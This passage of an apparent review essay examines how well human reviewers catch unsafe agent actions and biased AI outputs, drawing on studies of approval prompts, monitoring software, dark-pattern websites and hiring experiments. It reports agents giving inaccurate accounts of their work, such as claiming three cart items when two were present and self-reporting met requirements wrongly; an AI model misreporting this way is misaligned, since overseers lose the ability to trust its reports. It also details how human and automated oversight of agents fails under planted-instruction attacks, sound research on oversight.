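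The breakdown by type of violation is suggestive at best, because the groups are small and overlap. Volunteers approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations with the linked statement, compared with 29 of 80 with the log. In 12-step tasks, they approved 13 of 60 harmful requests with the statement and 20 of 60 with the log. But when the violation depended on a chain across several steps, they wrongly approved 7 of 30 requests with either display. The researchers suspect that one statement is too compressed for such cases and that reviewers may need a diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

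The linked statement also raised the false alarm rate from 8.3% with the plain prompt to 14.2%, doubled the median decision time, and led volunteers to rate the work as considerably more demanding. In the earlier hypothetical of 1,000 calls with 20 harmful ones, reviewers would stop 9 harmful and about 82 harmless calls with the plain prompt, and 15 harmful and about 139 harmless calls with the linked statement. Real figures would probably differ, since half the requests in the experiment were harmful and people who rarely meet a harmful request may pay less attention.

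### Whether the software finds the consequence

In the experiment, Hossain and colleagues assumed that the statements on the screen were correct. In use, the software has to find the consequence itself, so they tested that part separately, without reviewers. They gave the software 120 moments at which an agent was about to break the user's restriction. It flagged 107 (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. On 120 matched harmless moments, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice.

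They then let the software block every violation and every unknown while two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, carried out tasks containing planted instructions. Harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 of 120 runs with Llama and from 58 to 7 with Qwen. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

The full version of the software caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations. With lineage tracking removed it caught 48, and with no memory of accumulated effects it caught 16. When it could not compare actions with the user's restriction, it caught 30 and raised three times as many false alarms. A general warning that a file contains sensitive data is therefore a poor substitute for checking what the user prohibited.

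These figures come from scripted attacks and a complete record of the agent's actions. When the researchers withheld part of the record, the software caught only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations. Blocking every unknown then reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%. They suggest sending unknowns to a reviewer instead and stating what evidence is missing. This would use people where their judgement adds most, though a reviewer who lacks the same evidence may have to investigate before deciding.

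A violation that the software misses is worse, because the screen may then look reassuring. Hossain and colleagues did not test how reviewers respond to a wrong or incomplete statement, and they say this needs to be studied next.

### When a clearer display raises false confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) contains some evidence on that question. It reports three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm, using Magentic-UI, an interface for agents that work in a web browser. In the later two studies, participants judged finished answers instead of approving actions in advance, but finding an error in a long record is about as hard in both cases.

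In the first study, participants ran three set tasks at once and could check the agent's work in the ordinary display, which lists its steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to compare annual aquarium passes with daily tickets, and the agent and participant got the answer wrong in 10 of 12 completed attempts. In six of them, the agent could not find a youth price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. In another task, a participant read that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held only two.

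The second study compared three shorter displays of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to screenshots, and a "specification" listing the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. They also took longest with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process had looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows the process but hides mistakes within a step.

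For the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the agent's full record, so that clicking a requirement showed the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong.

Participants who correctly spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. The paper reports this as an effect size of −0.65 standard deviations, but the interval (−1.54 to 0.12) includes zero. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.9% to 77.1% (35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48). The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain did not come from catching more errors.

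With the new display, their average confidence about those 11 mistakes rose from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale, an effect of 0.85 with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88. The size of the effect is very uncertain with so few cases, but the direction is worrying because a reviewer who feels sure of a decision has no reason to look again or ask a colleague.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks on the display contributed to the false confidence. They had prepared the annotations by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the screen showed a tick beside it. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

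By contrast, in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, confidence matched accuracy slightly better with the linked statement than with the plain log. This may be because their display drew on recorded calls and gave no verdict, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Even an accurate record covers only what the agent did. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find, and which other sources it could have used. The last display partly addressed this by marking a requirement as "unknown" when evidence was missing and "contradicted" when the evidence went against it. One participant said they could check individual facts but not whether the search had been complete.

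## How often reviewers catch unsafe actions

Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were harmful, and the volunteers only had to judge them. A developer using a coding agent may approve hundreds of commands before a dangerous one comes up, usually while working on something else. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a much larger test in conditions closer to the developer's, and its reviewers caught about one dangerous command in seven.

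### One dangerous command in a session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a seeded test, in which an experimenter places a known harmful item where it can do no damage and checks whether the reviewer stops it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could never run, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

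Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6% with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Anthropic's automated filter blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers who saw the dangerous prompt early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% of the time for testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but so could a difference between the two groups, which were made up of different people because each tester saw only one dangerous prompt. Testers who click without reading finish prompts quickly and are more likely to reach the fiftieth, so the late group may have had a larger share of careless testers even if nobody's attention declined.

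Fatigue within the session also can't explain most of the misses. If every tester had done as well as those who met the command early, the overall catch rate would still have been only about 17%. The causes of most of the misses must have been present almost from the start. Habits from earlier work and indifference towards a test machine are both plausible.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

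Anthropic also reports how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many click reflexively. That may be true, but the number alone can't establish it. The share of requests that a reviewer rejects depends on three quantities:

r = p × c + (1 − p) × f

Here r is the rejection rate, p is the share of requests that are harmful, c is the catch rate, and f is the false alarm rate. Anthropic's usage data give only r, which is 3%.

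In the earlier hypothetical of 1,000 calls, 20 of them harmful, two reviewers could each approve 97% of calls and have catch rates of 100% and zero. The first rejects all 20 harmful calls and 10 harmless ones, while the second rejects 30 harmless calls and approves every harmful one. If only one of the 1,000 calls were harmful, a reviewer who caught it and had the same approval rate would also have rejected 29 harmless calls. Some of those rejections may have been sensible, since users also refuse commands that would merely waste time.

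Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't accept everything. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command that lists the files in a folder, so attentive users would also reject plans more often than such commands. Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which requests were harmful, which is possible in a seeded test, where harmful requests are included deliberately.

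Self-reports support Anthropic's interpretation. Practitioners interviewed and surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when short of time. The researchers suggest that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, so it doesn't necessarily mean that people trust the agent more.

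### How much the experiment can support

Anthropic was about to make the filter the default for new sessions on most of its Claude Code plans, replacing most of the prompts, and it published the result to justify that change. Because a poor human catch rate supported the change, there is reason to look closely at what is missing from the result, though the motive doesn't make the number wrong.

The most important missing figure is the testers' false alarm rate, or how often they refused safe prompts. A group that refused 14% of all prompts at random would have had nearly the same catch rate without recognising any danger. Real users rejected only 3% of prompts, which suggests that people seldom refuse ordinary ones and makes random refusal an unlikely explanation. However, those users were different people doing different work.

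The testers may have caught fewer unsafe actions than working developers would, because the code wasn't theirs and they had no customers or colleagues to harm. A tester who assumed that the vendor's practice machine held nothing of value might understand a destructive command and approve it anyway. A developer would have more reason to reject a command that threatened their own database.

Other features of the test could have raised the catch rate. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The command was also clearly dangerous, whereas the invoice agent's request to send report.csv looked harmless unless the reviewer knew how the agent had built the file. It is hard to say whether the measured rate is too high or too low overall. A catch rate of 13.6% is good evidence that a prompt alone does not make people read, but weaker evidence of how often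 a particular company's engineers would stop a dangerous command.

The programmer Simon Willison accepted the general conclusion, writing in his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will clearly not lead to safe behaviour. He asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. The result for human reviewers would also benefit from independent confirmation, preferably by researchers who record false alarms and show each person several dangerous prompts at random points.

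Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, although its experiment did not test reviewers on such changes. People may do better when a request is unusual and the stakes are obvious, but the 1,053 sessions provide no evidence for or against this.

### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real use during May and June 2026. It had a language model grade sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data, on two scales from 0 to 10. The first scale measured the severity of any harm. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

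Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated filter. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often serious harm happens in ordinary use. The way the pipeline selects sessions could also create a gap between manual and filtered sessions, even if serious harm is equally common in both. Suppose there are 1,000 sessions of each kind, and six in each group involve serious harm. If the pipeline flags 100 manual sessions, including all six harmful ones, the rate is 6%. If it flags 250 filtered sessions, again including all six, perhaps because it flags the filter's refusals, the rate is 2.4%. Anthropic does not explain what triggers a flag, so this remains possible.

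Users also chose their own approval method, and some may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier. In some manual sessions, no person may have reviewed the harmful command, because the user had already allowed all commands of that type. A model assigned the grades, and Anthropic reports no comparison with human graders. The gap is consistent with the experiment's result, but on its own it is weak evidence that manual approval caused the extra harm.

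### Why people stop noticing

People watching for an occasional signal miss more signals as a session goes on, even though the signals are no harder to see. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and Bainbridge's half-hour limit comes from this kind of research. At an approval gate, the reviewer answers prompts instead of watching a quiet screen, but the prompts can also become monotonous because they look much alike and one click dismisses each of them.

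Reviewers are also more likely to miss unsafe actions when such actions are rare. People searching images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase X-ray, miss a larger share of targets when few images contain one. This is partly because they learn that there is usually nothing to find and stop searching sooner. They also need stronger evidence before they report a target.

Needing more convincing can be reasonable. Decision theory gives a rule for when a reviewer who wants to keep total costs low should stop a request:

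strength of the evidence > (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed harm) × (harmless requests ÷ harmful requests)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it is to appear with a harmful request than with a harmless one. When half the requests are harmful, the ratio of harmless to harmful requests is 1. When one in 1,000 is harmful, the ratio is 999, so the evidence has to be 999 times as strong to justify stopping a request, provided each kind of mistake is as bad as before. A reviewer following this rule will rightly let some doubtful requests through.

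This reasoning can excuse missing a borderline case, but hardly a plainly destructive command. Anyone who reads such a command has very strong evidence that it is unsafe, and missing it can do serious harm. Most of Anthropic's testers therefore either didn't read the prompt, didn't understand it or didn't care what happened to the machine.

The third mechanism is complacency, or reduced monitoring of automation that has been reliable. The risk is greater when the person has other work to do, because attention spent on a dependable system seems wasted. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about this. One said they checked the system's work at first, then decided it was doing well enough to be left alone. Another became careful again after the AI cited an article that did not exist.

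Dissanayake and colleagues then tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful. They asked 36 programmers to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with an error that made the supplied checks fail, and one with a silent defect that the checks missed. The researchers warned participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee a correct solution. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%.

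A visible failure seemed to help participants only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only one of 11 that came after an intervening correct solution. The second figure comes from only six people, and the difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), so the study needs repeating. If the result holds up, visible failures would probably do little to help reviewers of reliable agents, who will usually see far more than one correct result between failures.

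The participants usually seemed unaware that they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unfixed defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on those tasks and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

Four of the agent's six solutions were wrong, so rarity can't explain these misses. The participants had to work out which test would expose the defect. Many ran only generic checks, and some produced evidence of the defect but misread it. Their task was closer to reviewing a report or code than to approving a command, and attention alone may not be enough to do it.

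### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied live monitoring by building 16 mock websites, each with one dark pattern, a design that manipulates people into choices against their interests. One site had a pre-ticked box to share the user's data, and another made an optional account look compulsory. Each of the 22 participants did eight of the tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, doing the other eight. The study counted letting a recording run as approval and skipping it as disagreement.

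According to the paper's text, supervision improved avoidance in 14 of 16 tasks. Its published rates show an improvement in ten, no change in four (where everyone avoided the trick whether working alone or supervising) and a decline in two. Some improvements were large. With the pre-ticked box, 33% of people avoided the trick when working alone and 80% did when supervising Operator. One of the declines was in account registration, where the rate fell from 40% to 25%. Each rate is based on only about 11 people.

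It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the people watching. Tang and colleagues had also tested Operator by itself, and in 11 of the tasks it avoided the trick without help. Someone watching a recording of such a run had nothing to correct. In the other five tasks, Operator had stopped to ask the user for confirmation, and supervisors did worst in exactly those five:

| Trick | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
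|---|---|---|
| Confusingly worded consent | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Pre-ticked box | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Forced disclosure of personal data | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Disguised or hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Unnecessary registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

In four of the five cases, people still did better than when they worked alone, so pairing them with an agent that asked for confirmation was useful. But with the last three tricks, at least half the supervisors let the manipulation succeed even though they could have stopped the agent. Several participants thought compulsory registration was normal on the web, and a confirmation request does little to change that belief.

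Much of the improvement came from caution. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and so avoided tricks they hadn't identified. Since every website contained a trick, the experiment couldn't measure how often participants would have stopped harmless tasks out of the same caution.

Supervision also narrowed what people looked at, which the researchers call attentional tunnelling. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of tasks after supervising, compared with 59% after working alone. Some looked only at the product Operator had chosen. One said the agent had clicked an item and "I did not even see other ones". Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent acted as it did. A reviewer at an approval gate may have the same narrow view, because the request usually shows only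 the option the agent chose.

### Experiments in which reviewers did better

Yan (2026) found in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that people who approve every action can do much better than Anthropic's testers. Thirty-four US residents from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, an airport trip and the tidying up afterwards. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the user's goals and 7 went beyond them, such as reading recent bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

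The participants stopped 142 of the 238 overreaching actions (60%) but only about 6% of the necessary ones, so they were clearly telling the two kinds apart. They took an average of 142 seconds to make all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds per decision.

The 60% is an average across actions that participants stopped at very different rates. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Yan counted this as overreach because nobody had asked for a call, but many users would probably be glad of it. Participants stopped 138 of the other 204 actions, or 68%. They stopped the public post most often, with 27 of the 34 refusing it. When a study counts helpful actions as bad, its catch rate partly measures whether participants agree with the researcher.

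Results would probably be worse in ordinary use. Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about how they would want an assistant to handle similar actions, which may have made them more alert. The day was short, and the assistant had no access to anyone's real money or messages. More than a third of the requests were overreaching, a far higher share than a user of a reasonably good assistant should see.

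In Yan's experiment, reviewers did not appear to catch bad requests more often when these made up a larger share of what they saw. For another group of 44 people, a model automatically approved eight necessary actions and passed on the other ten, seven of which were overreaching. This group stopped 54% of the overreaching actions, slightly less than the participants who saw all 18 actions. But bad requests were common in both groups, so the comparison barely tests how well reviewers do when only one request in hundreds is bad.

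The experiments produced very different catch rates:

| Experiment | Reviewers | How common the bad items were | Share stopped or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | one prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | four of six solutions, two with silent defects | 39% of silent defects |
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers | six of 12 requests | 45% to 76%, depending on the display |
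| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside the software industry | seven of 18 actions | 60% |

Reviewers caught the smallest share of bad items in the experiment where those items were rarest, as research on rare targets would predict. But the studies also differ in who took part, what they saw, what they had to lose and what counted as harmful. None varied only the rarity of harmful requests, so the table can't show how much of the difference rarity explains.

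Whether the reviewer has another job to do may matter as much. Participants in the experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues were there to judge requests, whereas each prompt interrupted the coding of Anthropic's testers. That gave the testers a reason to clear prompts quickly even in the first few minutes, which would fit the low catch rate among those who met the dangerous command early.

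The wording of the request also matters. Yan's participants read a plain-language description of each action, with the recipient, the data or the amount, but users of coding agents often see only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of file problems involving agents and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action ran with automatic approval, and 31 involved a prompt that gave the user too little information. One such prompt asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but allows whatever code the script contains. Even an attentive reviewer can't judge that request without opening the file. Because these reports describe cases that went wrong, they can't be used to calculate a catch rate, but they show that some approvals fail for reasons other than inattention.

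A reviewer's skill matters when the harm lies in technical detail. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The exact percentages are unreliable because the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, respectively, but the trend is what one would expect. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect, so it apparently helped people find an agent's mistakes less than knowing Python did.

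Reviewers can also notice a problem and carry on anyway. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, one participant saw that the agent was not taking aquarium prices from the official website, remarked that this rather defeated the purpose, and decided to trust it. This counts as a miss in catch rates, just like a prompt that nobody read, but a clearer display would not have prevented it.

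## Whether reviewers catch biased outputs

A biased agent can do damage even when no single output is identifiably wrong, whereas a command that wipes a disk is harmful by itself.

### A pattern that no single case shows

Suppose an agent screens applications for a graduate scheme and recommends whom to interview. The men and women are equally well qualified, but it recommends 60% of the men and 45% of the women. With 200 applicants in each group, that is 120 men and 90 women. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, a statistician would compare it with its standard error, which is the typical size of its chance variation:

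standard error = √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.049

The gap of 0.15 is about three standard errors. If the agent treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about three times in 1,000. With 20 applicants in each group, the same percentages mean 12 men and 9 women. The standard error is then about 0.156, so the gap is about one standard error. Chance would produce a gap at least that large in roughly four batches out of ten.

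A reviewer who looks at one case at a time can't see either gap. The screen shows one woman and a reason for rejecting her, such as little management experience, which may well be true. Keeping a tally would not help much. If ten reviewers share the 400 applications equally, each handles about 20 men and 20 women, and each would be right to think that a difference of 12 to 9 could be due to chance.

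If women had been interviewed at the same rate as men, 30 more women would have got an interview, but nobody can identify which 30. This makes it hard to count the biased outputs that a reviewer stopped. Researchers can instead measure how much of the gap between men's and women's interview rates remains after review.

The example assumes that the groups are equally qualified, but real groups may differ. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) distinguishes individual fairness, where people with the same attributes receive similar predictions, from group fairness, where demographic groups receive proportionally similar outcomes. A reviewer needs at least one comparable applicant to check individual fairness and many applicants to check group fairness.

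### Choosing between equally good candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how people screen résumés when given biased AI recommendations. They recruited 575 people in the United States and obtained usable data from 528. Each participant completed four rounds of screening for jobs drawn from 16 occupations, half of them high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half low-status, such as housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates for interview. Two candidates were White men, two were equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth was unqualified. Names and memberships of student or ethnic organisations indicated race.

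Participants had no AI in the first round. In the other three, they saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate level on racial preferences they had measured in three language models that rank résumés, and also tested the same bias in the opposite direction. Under severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates from one racial group and neither from the other.

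Participants had to pick three people, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate chose either a White or a non-White majority. The table compares how often the AI favoured White candidates with the estimated probability that participants chose a White majority.

| AI recommendation | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: participants |
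|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate, for White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate, for non-White candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe, for White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe, for non-White candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Participants' choices were close to the AI's under moderate bias, but they followed it slightly less closely under severe bias. For high-status jobs, the AI with a severe bias toward White candidates recommended them at a rate 50.7 points above the rate people chose on their own. Participants' choices moved 41.1 points in the same direction, or about 81% of the AI's shift. In the other three severe conditions, the share was between 67% and 81%.

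However, the four main candidates were equally qualified, so choosing the two that the AI recommended was reasonable in any one round. The unfairness appeared only when the researchers combined the rounds. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether people would follow an AI that preferred a clearly weaker White candidate. The participants were also members of the public working under time pressure. The analysis covers 1,526 of 2,300 rounds, after the researchers discarded 345 in which someone picked the unqualified candidate and 429 affected by an error in the recommendations.

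Distrusting the AI only partly protected people from its bias. In an exploratory analysis, people who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when severe bias matched familiar stereotypes, favouring White candidates for high-status jobs and non-White candidates for low-status ones. They changed their choices by 49.3% when equally severe bias ran the other way. They may have recognised the stereotypical bias but missed the reverse because it was unfamiliar.

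Some participants took an implicit association test before screening candidates, and others took it afterwards. The test times how quickly people sort words and pictures to measure how strongly they associate a racial group with high or low status. Many employers use such tests in unconscious bias training. For high-status jobs, participants who took the test first were about 13 percentage points more likely to prefer Black or Hispanic candidates. For Asian candidates, the difference appeared in low-status jobs, where participants who took the test first were 12.6 points less likely to prefer them.

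The University of Washington says in its summary of the experiment that bias dropped 13%, a stronger claim than the statistics support. The order of the two tasks significantly affected how choices differed between high-status and low-status jobs (p = 0.006), but no individual comparison was significant. Wilson and colleagues also report no significant interaction between taking the test first and the AI's recommendation. The test may have made choices less stereotyped in general without making people better at resisting a biased AI.

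### Professionals who knew about the bias

In a larger experiment, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan.

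The applicants were 528 real people who had already done a paid task. Job applicants had added numbers for five minutes, and loan applicants had decided how much of an investment to return to a lender. The professionals could see each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and they earned more if they chose applicants who had done better.

The researchers assigned 460 professionals to work alone, 477 with a "generic" AI and 474 with a "fair" one. The generic AI used gender and nationality in its predictions, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The fair AI did not receive either attribute. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

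The warning had no visible effect on how much professionals relied on the AI. They followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, but followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the one for Germans remained. With the generic AI, their choices shifted against women and Italians.

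Advice that people mostly ignore can still reverse the direction of gender bias, because small pushes in the same direction add up. If an AI always picks the man, and a reviewer follows it in one pair out of ten and chooses evenly in the rest, men will win 55% of the pairs and women 45%. That reviewer disagrees with the AI in nearly half the cases and still passes on a ten-point gap. Frequent overrides are therefore poor evidence that a reviewer is correcting bias.

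When asked what kind of applicant they favoured, German professionals tended to prefer Germans and Italian professionals tended to prefer Italians. These preferences predicted their choices about equally well whether they worked alone, with the fair AI or with the generic one, so removing bias from the AI did not remove this source of discrimination.

Thirteen of the professionals took part in follow-up interviews and workshops. They said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they never learned whether past decisions had turned out well. The interviewees were volunteers, so their views may not be typical.

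### Warning the reviewer in more detail

A general warning might fail because it doesn't give the reviewer the size or direction of the bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested a chart that shows both, along with how much each piece of information about a person contributes to the bias. Forty-eight people decided whether to grant parole to fictional candidates. Each made 8 decisions alone, 16 with AI recommendations, and 32 with recommendations and the chart.

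The study measured the gap between the shares of Black and White candidates each participant denied parole, regardless of which group was denied more often. The average gap fell from 27.1 percentage points without AI to 18.8 with recommendations and 14.4 with the chart. The paper concludes that the chart made decisions fairer.

The unequal numbers of decisions are a simpler explanation. Someone who flipped a coin for every candidate would have no racial preference, but would rarely deny parole to exactly equal numbers of each group. The expected gap would be 27.3 percentage points over 8 decisions, 19.6 over 16 and 14.0 over 32, almost exactly the gaps the study found. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the unequal numbers, but the coin-flip figures make it hard to attribute the improvement to the chart. The study also couldn't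 show whether reviewers catch a biased AI, because the researchers had balanced the recommendations across groups and generated the charts with random numbers.

### Changing how each case is reviewed

A pipeline could ask the reviewer to judge an applicant before revealing the agent's recommendation. This might have helped Wilson and colleagues' participants, who showed no clear racial preference when working alone. Gaudeul and colleagues' professionals preferred Germans, and judging first might only have preserved that preference. Neither experiment tested this approach. Wilson and colleagues did include a round without AI, but participants never received advice on the candidates in that round, so it can't show whether people keep their first judgement after seeing the AI's recommendation.

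Another option is to hide gender, ethnicity or nationality from the AI, the reviewer or both. Gaudeul and colleagues hid them from the AI but not from the professionals, with the mixed results described above. Hiding them from the reviewer as well might reduce the effect of personal preferences, but it wouldn't correct a recommendation that was already biased. It could even make the bias harder to notice, since a reviewer who can't tell which candidates are White can't see that the AI has recommended only White candidates. These details are also hard to hide completely. Even with the names deleted from Wilson and colleagues' résumés, a line such as "Treasurer, Black Student Union" would still reveal the candidate's race.

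The opposite approach is to show group membership and place comparable applicants side by side. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) came close to testing this with 260 German-speaking participants, most of whom had no experience in human resources. For each of two jobs, participants saw eight applicants on one screen and could change the scores that a simulated hiring algorithm had given them. Every applicant had an equally qualified match. In the biased version, the algorithm scored Turkish applicants about 10% lower than their German matches and never put them in its final selection.

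About 60% of the participants who saw the biased version did not report the bias, even when the researchers asked them directly. Still, participants who saw biased scores made more corrections than those who saw fair ones. Averaged over both jobs and both German–Turkish pairs, the published corrections imply that the biased scores led participants to close the gap by about four points more than fair scores did, which offset only part of the roughly ten-point penalty.

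The screen did not mark which applicants matched, so an explicit comparison might work better. A developer could submit the same application to a language-model agent twice, changing only the name, and show the reviewer both results. If the agent's answers vary from run to run, the developer would need to repeat the test several times to separate bias from chance. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) argues, however, that checks on matched pairs reveal isolated cases of unfairness but miss wider patterns that affect whole subgroups, and proposes software to search for those patterns.

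### Looking at many cases together

Auditing decisions in batches addresses the problem most directly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding "systemic" oversight to the real-time review of single outputs. People would examine data gathered over days or weeks, for instance to compare how an AI treats different groups, and then change the system or how the organisation uses it. The paper does not test whether this framework reduces discrimination.

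Some batch audits can happen before any harm occurs. The graduate scheme could hold all 400 recommendations until applications close, then compare the two groups before sending out rejections. A bank that answers loan applications within minutes can't wait, so some customers will receive unfair decisions before the pattern becomes clear. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) tests software that runs alongside a decision system and alerts staff once the evidence of unfair behaviour is strong enough. The paper reports that early alerts can significantly reduce the number of decisions an unfair system makes, but cannot prevent them all.

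An auditor also needs a rule for deciding when a gap is too large. One common benchmark requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. In the graduate scheme, 45% divided by 60% is 75%, so the agent fails whether there are 200 applicants per group or 20, although chance could easily explain the gap in the smaller batch. The rule can also be too lenient, since rates of 60% and 49% would pass even with 2,000 applicants in each group, when the gap would be about seven standard errors. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes fixed thresholds as one of the earliest and most basic methods, and traces the later move to confidence intervals and statistical tests.

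It may be unclear who gets to choose the fairness rule. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) considers a hypothetical company that sells a hiring system and adopts the 80% benchmark in its documentation, and questions whether an overseer at the employer using the system would be bound by the seller's standard. If so, the overseer might approve results that an employer with a stricter standard regards as discriminatory.

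The layout of an audit also affects whether reviewers catch bias. In *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination* (1994), people read about the qualifications and salaries of men and women in ten departments of an invented company. They easily spotted discrimination when the better-qualified gender earned less within a department. They had more difficulty when, for example, better-qualified women earned slightly more than the men but much less than their qualifications warranted. Even a careful auditor could therefore miss a large gap in a batch report that merely lists cases.

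An audit that covers only the agent's recommendations would miss any bias the reviewers add. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the decisions people make with AI support, including their overrides. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), an article about the same research, suggests giving decision-makers data on their own performance and potential biases. The experiment did not test either measure.

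### Changing who reviews

Replacing lay reviewers with experienced ones may not help much. In Wilson and colleagues' exploratory analysis, hiring experience, familiarity with AI in hiring, stated beliefs about race and scores on the association test did not improve predictions of participants' choices. In Gaudeul and colleagues' study, the generic AI shifted participants' decisions even though they were professionals.

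Attitudes towards the affected group may matter more. In Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's experiment, people with more negative attitudes towards Turkish people were more likely to miss the bias against Turkish applicants. Employers can't practically select reviewers on this basis, since people can easily hide such attitudes when a job depends on them. Pairing an Italian reviewer with a German one might offset some of the home-country preference that Gaudeul and colleagues found, but this is a guess, because their participants all decided alone.

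### The fairness case for human review

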